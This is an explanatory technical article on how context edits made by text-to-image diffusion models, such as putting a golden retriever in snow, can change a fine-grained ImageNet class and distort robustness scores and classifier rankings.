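# When changing the scene changes the class: fine-grained label drift in generated test images

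## What a context edit is and what counts as the same class

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list of classes. Researchers test its robustness on pictures that differ from its training pictures in some known way, such as the background or the weather. Photographing such scenes is slow and expensive, so many researchers now use text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. A *context edit* is a change to the scene of an image that should leave the labelled object as it was. The new picture takes its label, called the *nominal label*, from its source photograph or prompt, regardless of what it now shows. *Label drift* occurs when the picture no longer shows the class that the nominal label names.

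A tester wants to know whether a classifier still recognises a golden retriever in winter, so she gives an image generator a photograph of one on a lawn with the instruction "in the snow". The generator returns a dog on a snowfield, but with pricked ears, pale eyes and a grey and white coat. The picture is still labelled "golden retriever" in the test file, so when the classifier outputs "Siberian husky", the scoring script records an error. With enough pictures like this one, the tester will report that the classifier fails on snow scenes, even though it identified the dogs correctly.

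The example is invented, and there are few direct measurements of how often this happens. But it shows what we have to establish before we can interpret the score: which classes are on the list, what the generator did to the dog, and how specifically the label describes it.

### ImageNet's classes and its dogs

The usual list of classes comes from ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, plus 50 validation photographs per class. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers picked the classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. They allowed no class to be an ancestor of another, so a list that includes "golden retriever" cannot include "dog". In 2012 they replaced 90 of the classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. Breeds are the standard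 example of *fine-grained classes*, which differ only in small visual details. Golden retriever and Siberian husky are *sibling classes* because both fall under the broader category of dog.

Sources differ on how many dog breeds the class list contains. Russakovsky and colleagues give 120. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024), a paper on recognising images from unfamiliar classes, gives 126 dog-related classes. Counting from Chihuahua (class 151) to Mexican hairless (class 268) gives 118. The higher figures probably include wild relatives such as the dingo and the dhole, which have their own classes slightly later in the list. By any of these counts, about one class in eight is a dog.

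The snow example involves three adjacent ImageNet classes. In the class names that *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023) reproduces, number 248 is "Eskimo dog, husky", 249 is "malamute, malemute, Alaskan malamute" and 250 is "Siberian husky". The plain word "husky" belongs to class 248, but a person who calls the generated dog a husky has not yet identified its ImageNet class. *Fine-grained Categorization* (2013), the write-up of an entry for the 2012 breed-recognition task, uses husky breeds to illustrate how little two classes can differ.

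Researchers who study classifier errors tend to treat confusions of this kind as minor. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, went through all 1,000 classes and sorted those that an untrained person could reasonably confuse into 161 groups of between 2 and 31 classes. They treat a mix-up inside a group as minor. In Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues' *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), an expert panel rated it a minor mistake when a model took a kuvasz for a Great Pyrenees (both are large white dogs). Of the 378 mistakes that the panel upheld against one strong model, 64% were confusions between similar classes on the ImageNet list. A golden retriever and a husky are much easier to tell apart than these pairs. Confusing them should count against a classifier, so it is especially important not to record that error by mistake.

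The labels on the original photographs may also be wrong. ImageNet's creators searched the web for each class name and then asked paid online workers to confirm the results. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the workers saw one proposed label at a time and did not know the other classes. A worker who is shown a malamute and asked whether the image contains a Siberian husky is quite likely to say yes. ImageNet has 24 terrier breeds, and Tsipras and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect non-experts to tell them apart.

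Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found only 5 errors. That number looks much too low for classes that need an expert. For *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (2024), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues had a specialist relabel four classes from the weasel family. The original labels were correct for 68% of mink images, 44% of weasel, 32% of polecat and 2% of black-footed ferret. (Many of the remaining mink pictures were too unclear to call, rather than wrong.) More familiar animals are affected too. Kisel and colleagues estimate that nearly a quarter of the training images labelled "tiger cat", which WordNet defines as a cat with a striped coat, show actual tigers. These figures can't be applied to dogs, but the dog images were labelled by the same procedure. Some edited pictures will have a wrong label because the source photograph was already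 mislabelled, not because of the generator.

### How the generator makes the picture

The generators in these tests are mostly *diffusion models*, of which Stable Diffusion is the best known. Developers train one by adding random noise to captioned pictures and training a network to estimate that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise the network estimates, until a clean picture is left. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed code for the picture, which it turns into pixels at the end.

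The prompt has a say at every step. The program usually makes two noise estimates, one with the prompt and one with an empty text, and exaggerates the difference between them:

estimate used = empty-text estimate + *w* × (prompt estimate − empty-text estimate)

Setting *w* above 1 makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. The whole prompt influences the whole picture, and this loop generates the dog and the snow together rather than on separate layers.

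Such a model can put a retriever in the snow in two ways. One is to generate the picture from scratch with a prompt such as "a photo of a golden retriever in the snow". There is no original dog to match, so we can only require that the new dog belong to the right class. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) uses this method, but replaces the class name in the prompt with a *class token*, a string of numbers that takes the place of a word and is learned from the dataset's own images of the class.

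The other way is to edit a real photograph. In *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023), a captioning model describes the photograph, a language model changes one element of the caption, such as the background, and Stable Diffusion redraws the picture to fit. Changing a single word of a prompt can change the entire image, so *LANCE* borrows two techniques to preserve the rest of the picture. *Inversion* runs the diffusion process backwards, from the photograph to a noisy code from which the model can rebuild it. The rebuilt image tends to drift from the original, so the program also adjusts the encoding of the empty prompt at each step to keep the two close. *Prompt-to-prompt* editing then reuses, during part of the redrawing, the model's internal maps of how the parts of the original picture relate to each other and to the words of the caption. This keeps the layout in place while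 the new words take effect.

Prabhu and colleagues found that how long to reuse the maps of the picture's own parts depends on the size of the change, and that large changes need reuse for only a small share of the steps. Their examples of large changes are the background and the weather, which are what a context edit alters. Context edits therefore seem to preserve the least of the original photograph, including the dog, though Prabhu and colleagues do not measure the effect on breeds.

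LANCE then gives the edited image the original label. To protect that label, it discards any caption edit whose meaning is too close to the class name. But this filter checks only captions, so it won't catch the error if the caption still contains "golden retriever" and the model generates a husky.

### Four outcomes

Whichever method the tester uses, the object can come out in one of four states.

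| What happens to the object | Example | Is the nominal label still right? |
|---|---|---|
| Class and appearance kept | The same golden retriever, now standing in snow | Yes |
| Class kept, appearance changed | A golden retriever with a thicker coat; a plate that has lost its food | Yes |
| Class changed to a sibling | A Siberian husky where the retriever stood | No |
| No recognisable class | A furry shape that merges into a snowdrift; a snowfield with no dog at all | No |

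Putting a retriever in snow is a clean test of the effect of snow only if the dog itself stays the same. A thicker coat would be a *confounding shift*, an unrequested change that accompanies the requested one and may affect accuracy even though the label still holds. The best-documented case is plates. Vendrow and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion almost always draws them empty, whereas ImageNet's plates usually have food on them. An empty plate is still a plate, so the label holds, but the missing food reduced a classifier's accuracy far more than the grass they had requested.

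When Vendrow and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with plain class names, some of the images visibly differed from ImageNet's own. One of their examples shows a different subspecies of wolf, which is the closest case in the same paper to a change of class. ImageNet has separate classes for timber wolf, white wolf and red wolf, so a mismatch like that can cross a class boundary. The prompt included no scene, so not every wrong animal in a snow picture is caused by the snow.

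Studies that ask people to check generated pictures often report only whether each picture shows its intended class. A picture that doesn't is an *out-of-class image*, a term that covers both the husky and the snowdrift. The difference between them matters when scoring a classifier. Husky is on the list of classes, so a good classifier will label that picture correctly and be marked wrong. No class on the list fits the snowdrift, so the classifier's answer is almost no evidence of how well it recognizes dogs.

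There is also no sharp line between a changed appearance and a changed class. If an edit gives a malamute a heavier coat and a broader head, an expert might still call it a malamute or might call it an Eskimo dog, and the people who check the images are seldom experts.

### The same husky under different labels

Suppose the label had been "dog" instead of "golden retriever". The nominal label would then be correct for the same generated image of a husky, and there would be no label drift.

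The ImageNet challenge used both fine and broad labels. Its classification task labels dogs by breed. For the task of locating objects in a picture, Russakovsky and colleagues merged the fine classes into 200 broad ones, including "dog", and reused many of the same photographs. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* takes 100 dog classes and sets up one training task that keeps them separate and another that merges them into a single class beside 99 classes of other things. For a classifier trained on the merged task, a retriever that becomes a husky has not changed class. Drift therefore depends on the label set as well as the picture, and a figure for how often a generator "changes the class" means little unless the reader knows how fine the labels are.

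A change of breed can still cause problems when the label is coarse. Vendrow and colleagues describe a dataset that contains only certain breeds, while the generator may produce a quite different set for "dog". Every picture then has a correct label, but accuracy may still fall because the classifier was not trained on those breeds. The change is a confounding shift here, though it would be label drift if the labels named breeds.

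Changing a dog's breed would invalidate a test of the label "golden retriever", but it can be a fair test of "dog sled". Prabhu and colleagues take a photograph labelled "dog sled", which a standard classifier gets right, and change the breed of the dogs. The classifier's prediction turns out to be highly sensitive to the breed. This is a real weakness, because the label is still correct after the change.

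The wording of the prompt matters in the same way. "A dog in the snow" leaves the breed open, so a generator that produces a husky has followed the prompt, and the picture is a valid test image under the label "dog". A problem arises only if someone gives it a breed label, for instance because the prompt began as a loose description of a golden retriever photograph and the file kept that photograph's label. LANCE reduces this risk by giving the label to the captioning model. A tester who wants to score breeds has to name the breed in the prompt and still has to check which breed the generator produced.

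## Why changing the scene can change the breed a generator draws

A generator might draw a husky for "a dog in the snow" because many of the training pictures of dogs in snow show huskies. Drawing a husky for "a golden retriever in the snow" would require a further fault in the generator, and the evidence for such a fault is much weaker.

### When the prompt leaves the breed open

Suppose that huskies make up 5% of the dog pictures in a generator's training set, that 40% of husky pictures show snow, and that 2% of the pictures of other dogs do. (These numbers are invented.) Out of 10,000 dog pictures, 500 show huskies, and 200 of those have snow in them. The other 9,500 include 190 with snow. A generator that matched its training data exactly would draw a husky for "a dog in the snow" in 200 cases out of 390. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

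P(husky | snow) = (0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.020 / 0.039 ≈ 51%

The same generator would draw a husky only 5% of the time for the prompt "a dog". The husky share in snow depends heavily on how rare snow is in pictures of other dogs. If 5% of those pictures show snow, the share falls to about 30%. The scene can matter even when it doesn't make a breed the most likely one. If huskies are only 1% of dog pictures and the other original numbers stay the same, they still make up 17% of the dogs in snow.

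In real training captions, animals from the same setting are named together more often than animals from different settings. Byun, Park and colleagues (2025), in *DOS*, searched the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images whose filtered subset probably went into many generators. For each pair of animals, they divided the number of captions that name both by the number that name at least one. The average was 0.992% for pairs from the same kind of place, such as goat and sheep, and 0.024%, about forty times lower, for pairs from different places, such as camel and penguin. The same calculation for breed names and the word "snow" would give real numbers to replace the invented ones above, but Byun and colleagues counted only pairs of animals.

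Generators seem to reproduce these associations. *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that "a duck" almost always comes with water and "a polar bear" with snow, though it gives no rates. Its examples go from animal to scene and the husky example from scene to animal, but the underlying correlation is the same. With the invented numbers, huskies and snow occur together about ten times as often as they would if they were unrelated, whichever of the two the prompt mentions.

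The association may already be in the prompt's encoding. Stable Diffusion encodes prompts with the text half of CLIP, a model that places images and text in one space so that a picture lies close to its caption. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) derives from CLIP's training objective that the more often an object and a scene occur together, the more training pulls the text for the object towards pictures of the scene. The derivation treats CLIP as a recognition model, so this effect is only a plausible source of bias in a generator.

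### When the prompt names the breed

By Bayes' rule, a generator that had learned its training data perfectly would draw a retriever nearly every time it was asked for "a golden retriever in the snow". In the invented numbers, snow favours a husky over any other dog by 20 to 1, but the words "golden retriever" are much stronger evidence for a retriever, because hardly anyone writes them under a picture of a husky. If they appear with half of all retriever pictures and with one husky picture in 10,000, they favour the retriever by 5,000 to 1. A generator that draws a husky, or a retriever with a husky's ears, has failed to combine the breed and the scene properly.

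Generators often fail in roughly this way. Huberman and colleagues describe a *contextual contradiction*, in which one part of a prompt calls up an association that conflicts with another part. In their main example, a generator asked for a butterfly in a bee's hive draws a butterfly on a flower. They wrote 40 such prompts and had GPT-4o, a model that reads both images and text, grade how well each picture matched its prompt on a scale from 20 to 100. FLUX, a recent generator, averaged 57.16 on these prompts and 93.46 on simple ones.

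Some of that gap may come from the prompts being strange in other ways. But Huberman and colleagues also tried replacing the conflicting word with a compatible one during the early steps, then switching to the full prompt, without retraining the generator. The score on the contradictory prompts rose to 66.16, and the score on the simple ones hardly changed (93.06). So the conflict between associations probably causes some of the failures.

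It is less clear that the generator gets the object wrong rather than the scene. In the butterfly picture, it kept the butterfly and left out the hive. The equivalent in our test would be a golden retriever on a lawn with no snow. The context edit would have failed, but the label would still be correct. The alignment score does not distinguish a missing scene from a wrong breed.

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how closely a generator ties a class to its background. The researchers turned Stable Diffusion 2 into a classifier by adding noise to a picture, having the model estimate the noise once for each candidate class name, and choosing the name that gave the smallest error. They compared it with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP that uses the same text encoder as Stable Diffusion 2, on images from 20 ImageNet classes whose backgrounds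 earlier researchers had altered.

| Background | Stable Diffusion 2 accuracy | OpenCLIP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.43% | 97.52% |
| Redrawn from the class name | 96.95% | 99.62% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.76% | 92.00% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.38% | 90.10% |
| Removed | 81.30% | 97.14% |

The object is the same in every row. A background drawn to suit the class name makes Stable Diffusion more accurate, and a conflicting one lowers its accuracy by 15 to 19 points. Its noise estimates for a class name therefore depend a good deal on what surrounds the object. Stable Diffusion uses the same kind of estimate when it generates images, but these figures don't measure how often it would draw the wrong dog. The classifier adds up the error over the whole picture, so a large background can outweigh a small object, whereas during generation each part of the picture gets its own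 correction. Fathi and colleagues leave the link to generation for later study.

Byun and colleagues tested whether animals in generated pictures take on each other's features. They gave the generator prompts of the form "a camel and a polar bear" and used a vision-language model to classify each object as intact, mixed with the other, or absent. In SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, 22.5% of the pictures contained a mixed object when the two objects usually have different backgrounds, compared with 6.5% for pairs with similar shapes and 7.5% for pairs with similar textures. The newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 still mixed 17.5% of the pairs with different backgrounds, although the figure was 10.5% when a second vision-language model was used.

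In a more controlled comparison, Byun and colleagues paired many of the same animals with different partners, such as a goat with a sheep and then with an octopus. The share of pictures with both animals intact was at least 26.5 percentage points lower when the partner came from a different habitat, so an unfamiliar combination can damage the objects in a picture. But their prompts name both animals, while "a golden retriever in the snow" names only one, so any husky features would have to come from the word "snow" alone. Golden retrievers in snow are also fairly common in photographs, unlike goats with octopuses, so the conflict is probably weaker.

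*ContextBias* (2026) tests whether the visual attributes associated with a person's role persist when the scene changes. It keeps the role in the prompt fixed and varies the location and activity, comparing no context, a context that suits the role, and an unrelated one. The same design would measure breed drift directly if breed names replaced the roles and the attributes were coat, ears and markings.

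### Guidance can strengthen more than the scene

The step that exaggerates the difference between the noise estimates with and without the prompt is called *classifier-free guidance*, and the multiplier *w* is the guidance scale. One network can make both estimates because developers leave out the caption for a random share of the training pictures (10% is a typical figure). Removing the estimated noise moves the picture towards more probable pictures, so the difference between the two estimates corresponds to whatever makes the prompt a more likely caption. At each step, guidance therefore steers towards pictures in proportion to

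P(picture) × P(prompt | picture)^*w*

The finished pictures follow this formula only approximately, but it shows where a side effect could come from. Early in generation, the picture is mostly noise, and it is unclear whether it contains snow. A pale patch of ground makes the caption "in the snow" more likely, and so does the blurred shape of a grey and white dog, because huskies in the training pictures often stood in snow. Guidance therefore strengthens both the pale ground and the grey and white dog.

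We can put bounds on the effect by returning to the dog of no stated breed. Suppose the breed were the only clue to whether there was snow. With *w* = 2, the husky share would be 0.05 × 0.40² divided by (0.05 × 0.40² + 0.95 × 0.02²), which is about 95%, up from 51%. If the snow is already visible, the breed adds no information about the caption, so both kinds of dog get the same boost and the share stays at 51%. A real picture moves from something like the first situation to the second as the noise clears. The final share has to be measured, and these bounds rest on invented numbers.

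Naming the breed works against the scene's effect on it, since *w* strengthens "golden retriever" along with "in the snow". *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) includes a simple experiment that suggests this could help. The data are single numbers in two clusters, around −1 and +1, and a large guidance scale pushes the samples away from the midpoint between them. By analogy, strong guidance on a breed name should produce a more distinct example of that breed. The formula doesn't determine whether this outweighs the scene's effect.

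Guidance can also amplify unrequested correlations. In *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), a diffusion model is trained on handwritten digits, each of which mostly appears in one colour. At a high guidance scale, the digits 0 to 5 appear in their usual colours more reliably than in the training data. For 6 to 9 the correlation weakens, and 9 loses its usual colour entirely. The colours for 0 to 5 are extreme, while the colour for 9 is mid-grey, the average over all the pictures. Guidance pushes away from the average, so it exaggerates features that stand out from the average and weakens those that don't.

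If the same holds for dogs, guidance would exaggerate features such as a husky's face mask and pale eyes, but no one has tested this on breeds. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) reports, in a different set-up, that a diffusion model trained on strongly correlated data amplifies the correlation. (Its guidance scale is *w* = 0 for the plain prompted estimate, which is *w* = 1 in the formula above.) *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) finds amplification in both coloured digits and the gender and race of people in text-to-image pictures. There is decent evidence that guidance can amplify correlations, but none yet that it amplifies the one between breed and snow.

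### How the word "snow" can affect the dog

The prompt enters the picture through *cross-attention*. A text encoder turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector. From each of these the network computes a *key*, which it uses for matching, and a *value*, which carries content. Each position in the half-finished picture has a *query*. The network compares that query with all the keys, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and gives the position the weighted average of the values:

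*A* = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*), output = *AV*

*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the length of a key. For each word, the weights *A* form a map of where in the picture the word has an effect. According to the summary of earlier work in *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026), cross-attention encodes the layout of a picture, and its keys and values link objects to their attributes.

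*Leakage* occurs when an attribute of one word ends up on another word's object. The weights are never exactly zero, so a position on the dog's back receives a little of the value for "snow". If the network learned that value from pictures full of huskies, the value may include a trace of thick grey fur as well as white ground. Leakage can also happen before the drawing starts, because a text encoder adjusts each word's vector to fit the rest of the prompt. The vector for "retriever" could therefore already contain something of "snow".

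Leakage does happen while the generator is drawing. Fathi and colleagues took a picture of a table and a round clock and had Stable Diffusion rebuild it with the prompt "a square table and another object". Square forms appeared on the clock, while the table hardly changed. When they left out the word "square", the effect disappeared. In another test, the prompt "a purple carrot" moved the attention map for "carrot" onto an aubergine. These demonstrations are clear but cover only a handful of pictures, and both prompts state the attribute, whereas a prompt for a snow scene doesn't mention "grey fur".

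Huberman and colleagues found that a word can add something to a picture that the prompt doesn't mention. In pictures for "a howling wolf", the map for "howling" covers both the wolf's mouth and the moon. This supports the idea that "snow" could add more than snow. But the moon appeared in the sky without changing the wolf, and the breed would change only if the extra content affected the dog itself.

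The text encoder seems less likely to be the cause. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) encoded a full prompt, blanked out every vector except those of one word or phrase, and generated a picture from what remained. If the picture showed another item from the prompt, and that item did not appear when they encoded the word or phrase by itself, information had passed between the two. This happened in 10.65% of 15,950 pairs, as judged by a vision-language model that agreed with human annotators 81% of the time. For "a green dog", the picture generated from the "dog" vector showed no green.

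The serious errors Kaplan and colleagues found mostly involve words with two meanings. For example, "A standing zebra to the right of a city bus station" produces a zebra crossing. They collected 110 such prompts, and two versions of FLUX misread 79% and 94% of them. Those rates are high because the researchers chose prompts that tend to fail. When they replaced the misread word's vector with one encoded without the distracting context, the rates fell to 20% and 14%, which is good evidence that the encoder caused those errors. "Golden retriever" has only one common meaning, so it should be fairly safe from this kind of error.

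In some generators, putting the breed before the scene gives the breed some further protection. In CLIP's text encoder, information passes only from earlier words to later ones. The vectors for the breed can therefore contain information about the snow in "a snowy field with a golden retriever", but not in "a golden retriever in the snow", although the vector at the end of the text combines everything. FLUX mainly uses T5, an encoder in which information passes both ways. If information from scene words in the breed's vectors affects which breed is drawn, reversing the order of breed and scene should change the drift rate more in generators that rely on CLIP.

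In one case, a drastic change of scene apparently did not change the class. Byun and colleagues subtracted the encoding of "Desert" from that of "Arctic" and added the difference to the vectors that summarise the prompt "A camel". The desert became an arctic landscape and the camel stayed a camel. This is a single example, though, and "camel" is a broad label that would still apply if the animal had changed from one hump to two.

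A developer also can't simply stop the words in a prompt from affecting each other. Li, Chang and Chen (2025) find in *How Bias Binds* that certain combinations of object and attribute can amplify a generator's biases, and that it is hard to reduce the bias without losing relations that the prompt needs. In "a white dog in the snow", for example, the word "white" has to affect how the generator draws the dog.

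### Why editing a real photograph does not solve the problem

Editing a photograph should make drift less likely, since the program starts with a picture of a real golden retriever. The techniques that LANCE combines determine how much of the dog the program keeps.

The inversion step relies on DDIM, a way of running a diffusion model that adds no fresh randomness between steps. The same starting noise therefore always leads to the same picture, and the steps can run approximately in reverse. But each step introduces small errors, which guidance amplifies, so the rebuilt dog may differ from the original even before the scene is changed to snow.

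*Null-text inversion* corrects for this. The program runs the inversion with weak guidance and stores the codes along the way as a reference path. It then runs forwards with normal guidance and adjusts the vector for the empty text, ∅_k, at each step so as to minimise

‖*z*_{k−1} − S(*ẑ*_k, ∅_k, *c*)‖²

Here *z*_{k−1} is the next code on the reference path, *S* stands for one denoising step, *ẑ*_k is the current code and *c* is the caption of the original photograph. With these adjustments the program reproduces the photograph nearly intact, but it makes them using the old caption. Once "on a lawn" becomes "in the snow", the calculation doesn't guarantee that the dog will stay the same.

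*Prompt-to-prompt* editing is meant to keep the same dog when the caption changes. In the steps that reuse the original image's cross-attention maps, it keeps the old *A* for the words the two captions share and takes the values *V* from the new caption. "Retriever" still acts on the same region of the picture, but the new values and the rest of the network's computation, which the surrounding snow now affects, determine what fills that region.

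The maps that relate the picture's own parts to each other, called *self-attention* maps, also keep the dog from changing. Prabhu and colleagues could reuse them only briefly when they changed the background or the weather, because reusing the lawn's structure for too long prevents the program from replacing the lawn with a snowfield. A change of scene therefore introduces the misleading association and also shortens the time the maps can be reused. The edits that most need the maps to preserve the dog seem to be the ones that can use them least, though this is an inference.

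LANCE chooses the fraction automatically. It tries a range of values and uses CLIP to check whether the change between the two pictures points in the same direction as the change between the two captions:

cos(*E*_I(new picture) − *E*_I(old picture), *E*_T(new caption) − *E*_T(old caption))

*E*_I and *E*_T are CLIP's encodings of images and text. The program also requires the new picture to match the new caption better than the old one. Neither check directly tests whether the dog is still the same breed. If CLIP associates huskies with snow, a dog that has become slightly more like a husky might score better, though this too is untested.

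A dog's breed can change even if its outline is perfectly preserved. A golden retriever and a Siberian husky standing side-on have similar silhouettes, and they differ mostly in the colour and texture of the coat, the markings on the face, and the eyes. Their ears also change the silhouette, but ears are small, and attention maps may miss them because the maps are much coarser than the finished picture.

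When Huberman and colleagues used the prompt "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", they got a night scene with a moon. They tried again, starting with "dog" and "bird" in place of "wolf" and "bat", and switched to the real prompt partway through. The daylight stayed, and the dog and bird turned into a wolf and a bat. A layout made for a dog could therefore hold a wolf, which differs from a dog about as much as a husky does. The example shows that an animal's identity can still change after its position and pose are fixed, but the researchers changed the word on purpose, so it doesn't show that snow would have the same effect.

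They assign the layout and the main areas of colour to the first three of 50 steps, and the shape and pose of objects to the next four, with finer details coming later. Prompt-to-prompt normally reuses the old maps in the early steps, so a short period of reuse would end before the program draws the face and the texture of the fur. A large golden area might therefore survive while the ears and markings change. The likely result would be a yellowish dog with some husky features, which is harder to label than a clean switch from one breed to the other.

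## How a changed label enters the accuracy drop

The result of a robustness test is usually a single number, the *measured drop*, which is accuracy on the unedited pictures minus accuracy on the edited ones, both scored against nominal labels. Label drift can account for part of this drop, and we can calculate how much with simple algebra.

### Splitting the drop in two

Let *a*₀ be the classifier's accuracy before editing and *d* the share of edited pictures that have drifted. On the edited pictures that kept their class, its accuracy is *k*. On the drifted ones it still gives the nominal label at a rate *b*, and the scoring script counts those answers as correct. Accuracy on the whole edited set is therefore (1 − *d*)*k* + *db*, and

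measured drop = *a*₀ − (1 − *d*)*k* − *db* = (*a*₀ − *k*) + *d*(*k* − *b*)

Here *a*₀ − *k* is the loss on pictures whose labels still hold, and *d*(*k* − *b*) is what drift adds to it.

Suppose a tester edits 1,000 photographs of golden retrievers, with *a*₀ = 0.80, *d* = 0.10, *k* = 0.76 and *b* = 0.10. (These numbers are invented, as are the others in this section that have no source.)

| After editing | Pictures | Correct before | Counted as correct after |
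|---|---|---|---|
| Still a golden retriever | 900 | 720 | 684 |
| Drifted | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 694 |

The measured drop is 10.6 points. Accuracy on valid pictures falls 4.0 points, from 80% to 76%, and drift adds the other 6.6. The drifted pictures account for 70 lost correct answers, or 7.0 points, but snow would presumably have caused 4 of those 70 errors even if the dogs had stayed retrievers. Someone who reads only the total will think that snow lowers this classifier's accuracy more than two and a half times as much as it does.

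With the same *k* and *b*, each percentage point of drift adds about two-thirds of a point to the drop, so a drift share of 6% is enough to match the real loss. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that edits which accidentally change the true class can confound a drop in accuracy, but they think such failures are rare enough that this is largely not a problem. That depends on the size of the drop. Theirs range from 4.2 to 8.0 points across four classifiers, so even a few per cent of changed labels could account for a good part of them.

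As a control, LANCE also rebuilt each photograph without changing its caption. A standard classifier, ResNet-50, scored 79.86% on both the originals and the rebuilt pictures, against 74.01% on the edited ones. The drop therefore probably doesn't come from a general defect in generated pictures. But the control can't detect label drift caused by a new scene, because the rebuilt pictures keep the original scene.

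### Comparing the same pictures before and after

The table is based on the assumption that the classifier did equally well on both groups of photographs before editing, which may be false. A retriever that is large, in focus and seen from the side is probably easier to edit without changing its breed than a small one half hidden by a bush, and it is also easier to classify.

Suppose the classifier originally recognised 738 of the 900 dogs whose labels stayed correct after the edit (82%) and only 62 of the 100 whose labels drifted. The totals in the table and the measured drop stay the same. Accuracy on the 900 has fallen from 82% to 76%, so the real loss on them is 6 points. Comparing them with all 1,000 originals (80%) would give a loss of only 4 points. If the 900 had been harder than average before the edit, the same comparison would overstate the loss.

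The *label-preserved drop* corrects for changed labels by comparing accuracy on the edited pictures that keep their label with accuracy on the same pictures before editing. In LANCE, Prabhu and colleagues instead compare accuracy on the edits that pass their checks with accuracy on the whole original set, and one photograph can contribute several edits while another contributes none.

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) uses a matched baseline. It generates series of pictures in which one starting image gets more and more snow, fog or some other change, and it scores classifiers only on series that stay valid at every severity. The pictures with no snow and heavy snow therefore come from the same starting images. However, this also removes a dog from the light-snow results if it drifts out of its class only in the heaviest snow, so the scores describe dogs that the generator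 can draw in heavy snow, which may not be typical.

A matched baseline also doesn't help if the filter removes valid pictures because they are hard. Of the 900 pictures that kept their class, the classifier got 684 right. If an automatic filter wrongly rejects 90 of them, including 60 that the classifier got wrong, accuracy on the rest is 654 out of 810, or 80.7%. If accuracy on those 810 was 80% before editing, the 4-point loss becomes a slight gain. Dünkel and colleagues saw a milder version of this. ResNet-50's accuracy dropped less on pictures filtered by how well CLIP matched them to the class name than on pictures checked by people, because the CLIP filter had removed more of the hard but valid ones.

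Even a properly matched, correctly filtered comparison doesn't isolate the effect of snow. The dog may also have a thicker coat or a different pose, and these confounding shifts remain in *k*. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always attribute a failure in their own benchmark to the change they asked for, because the generator's training data is biased.

### When drift favours the worse classifier

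Drift can make the ranking of classifiers unreliable, because the number of points each classifier loses depends on its *b*. A better classifier will often have a lower *b*, since it correctly labels the changed dog as a husky.

Suppose one classifier identifies breeds mainly by the face and markings, and another mainly by coat colour. On the valid pictures they score 78% and 76%. The drifted dogs have husky faces but are still rather yellow, so the first classifier labels only 5% of them golden retrievers, while the second labels 40% of them golden retrievers. With 10% drift, the first scores 0.9 × 78 + 0.1 × 5 = 70.7% and the second scores 0.9 × 76 + 0.1 × 40 = 72.4%. The second classifier is worse on both kinds of picture but scores higher overall. The first would need a lead of about 3.9 points on the valid pictures to match the second's overall score.

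Some evidence from real photographs suggests that wrong labels can change how classifiers rank. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag 5,440 suspicious labels among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and asked paid workers to check them. The workers rejected 2,916 of the labels and agreed on a replacement for 1,428. On those 1,428 images alone, the ranking of 34 classifiers nearly reversed when the researchers switched from the original labels to the corrected ones. NASNet, a large network, fell from 1st to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to 1st.

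That reversal probably exaggerates the difference between large and small networks. The algorithm used ResNet-50's predictions to choose the suspicious images and propose the new labels, which should favour ResNet-50 and closely related networks. ResNet-50 itself rose to 2nd. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks do badly because they have learned the habits of ImageNet's labellers, but the label errors from a generator that turns retrievers into huskies wouldn't follow those habits. So we can't assume drift will favour large networks too.

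Their result on prevalence is easier to carry over. Correction hardly changed the ranking on the whole validation set, because workers had replaced the labels of only 2.9% of the images they kept. When they removed correctly labelled images until relabelled ones made up about 9% of the set, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on corrected accuracy. At low rates of drift, a ranking may therefore still be right even if the size of the drop is wrong. A test with 10% drift is in the range where they saw two classifiers change places.

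### When the drop is too small

Drift can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. The term *d*(*k* − *b*) becomes negative if the classifier gives the nominal label more often on drifted pictures than on valid ones, which can happen if it relies on the scene. Suppose the nominal label is "Siberian husky", the edit adds snow, and 10% of the dogs come out as malamutes. A classifier that calls nearly every dog in snow a Siberian husky might have a *b* of 0.95. With *k* = 0.76, drift then reduces the measured drop by 1.9 points, because the scoring script marks "Siberian husky" as correct even when the dog is a malamute.

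A more common problem may be that the generator makes an animal look more typical of its class. This is a confounding shift rather than label drift, but it raises *k*. Some real huskies have brown eyes or no face mask. If an edit gives half the dogs the pale eyes and strong mask of a textbook husky, the classifier might recognise 84% of those dogs and 76% of the others. The average is 80%, the same as before editing, so the tester would conclude that the new scene did no harm. Removing drifted pictures won't reveal this, since no dog has changed class. The tester would have to compare the dogs' features before and after the edit.

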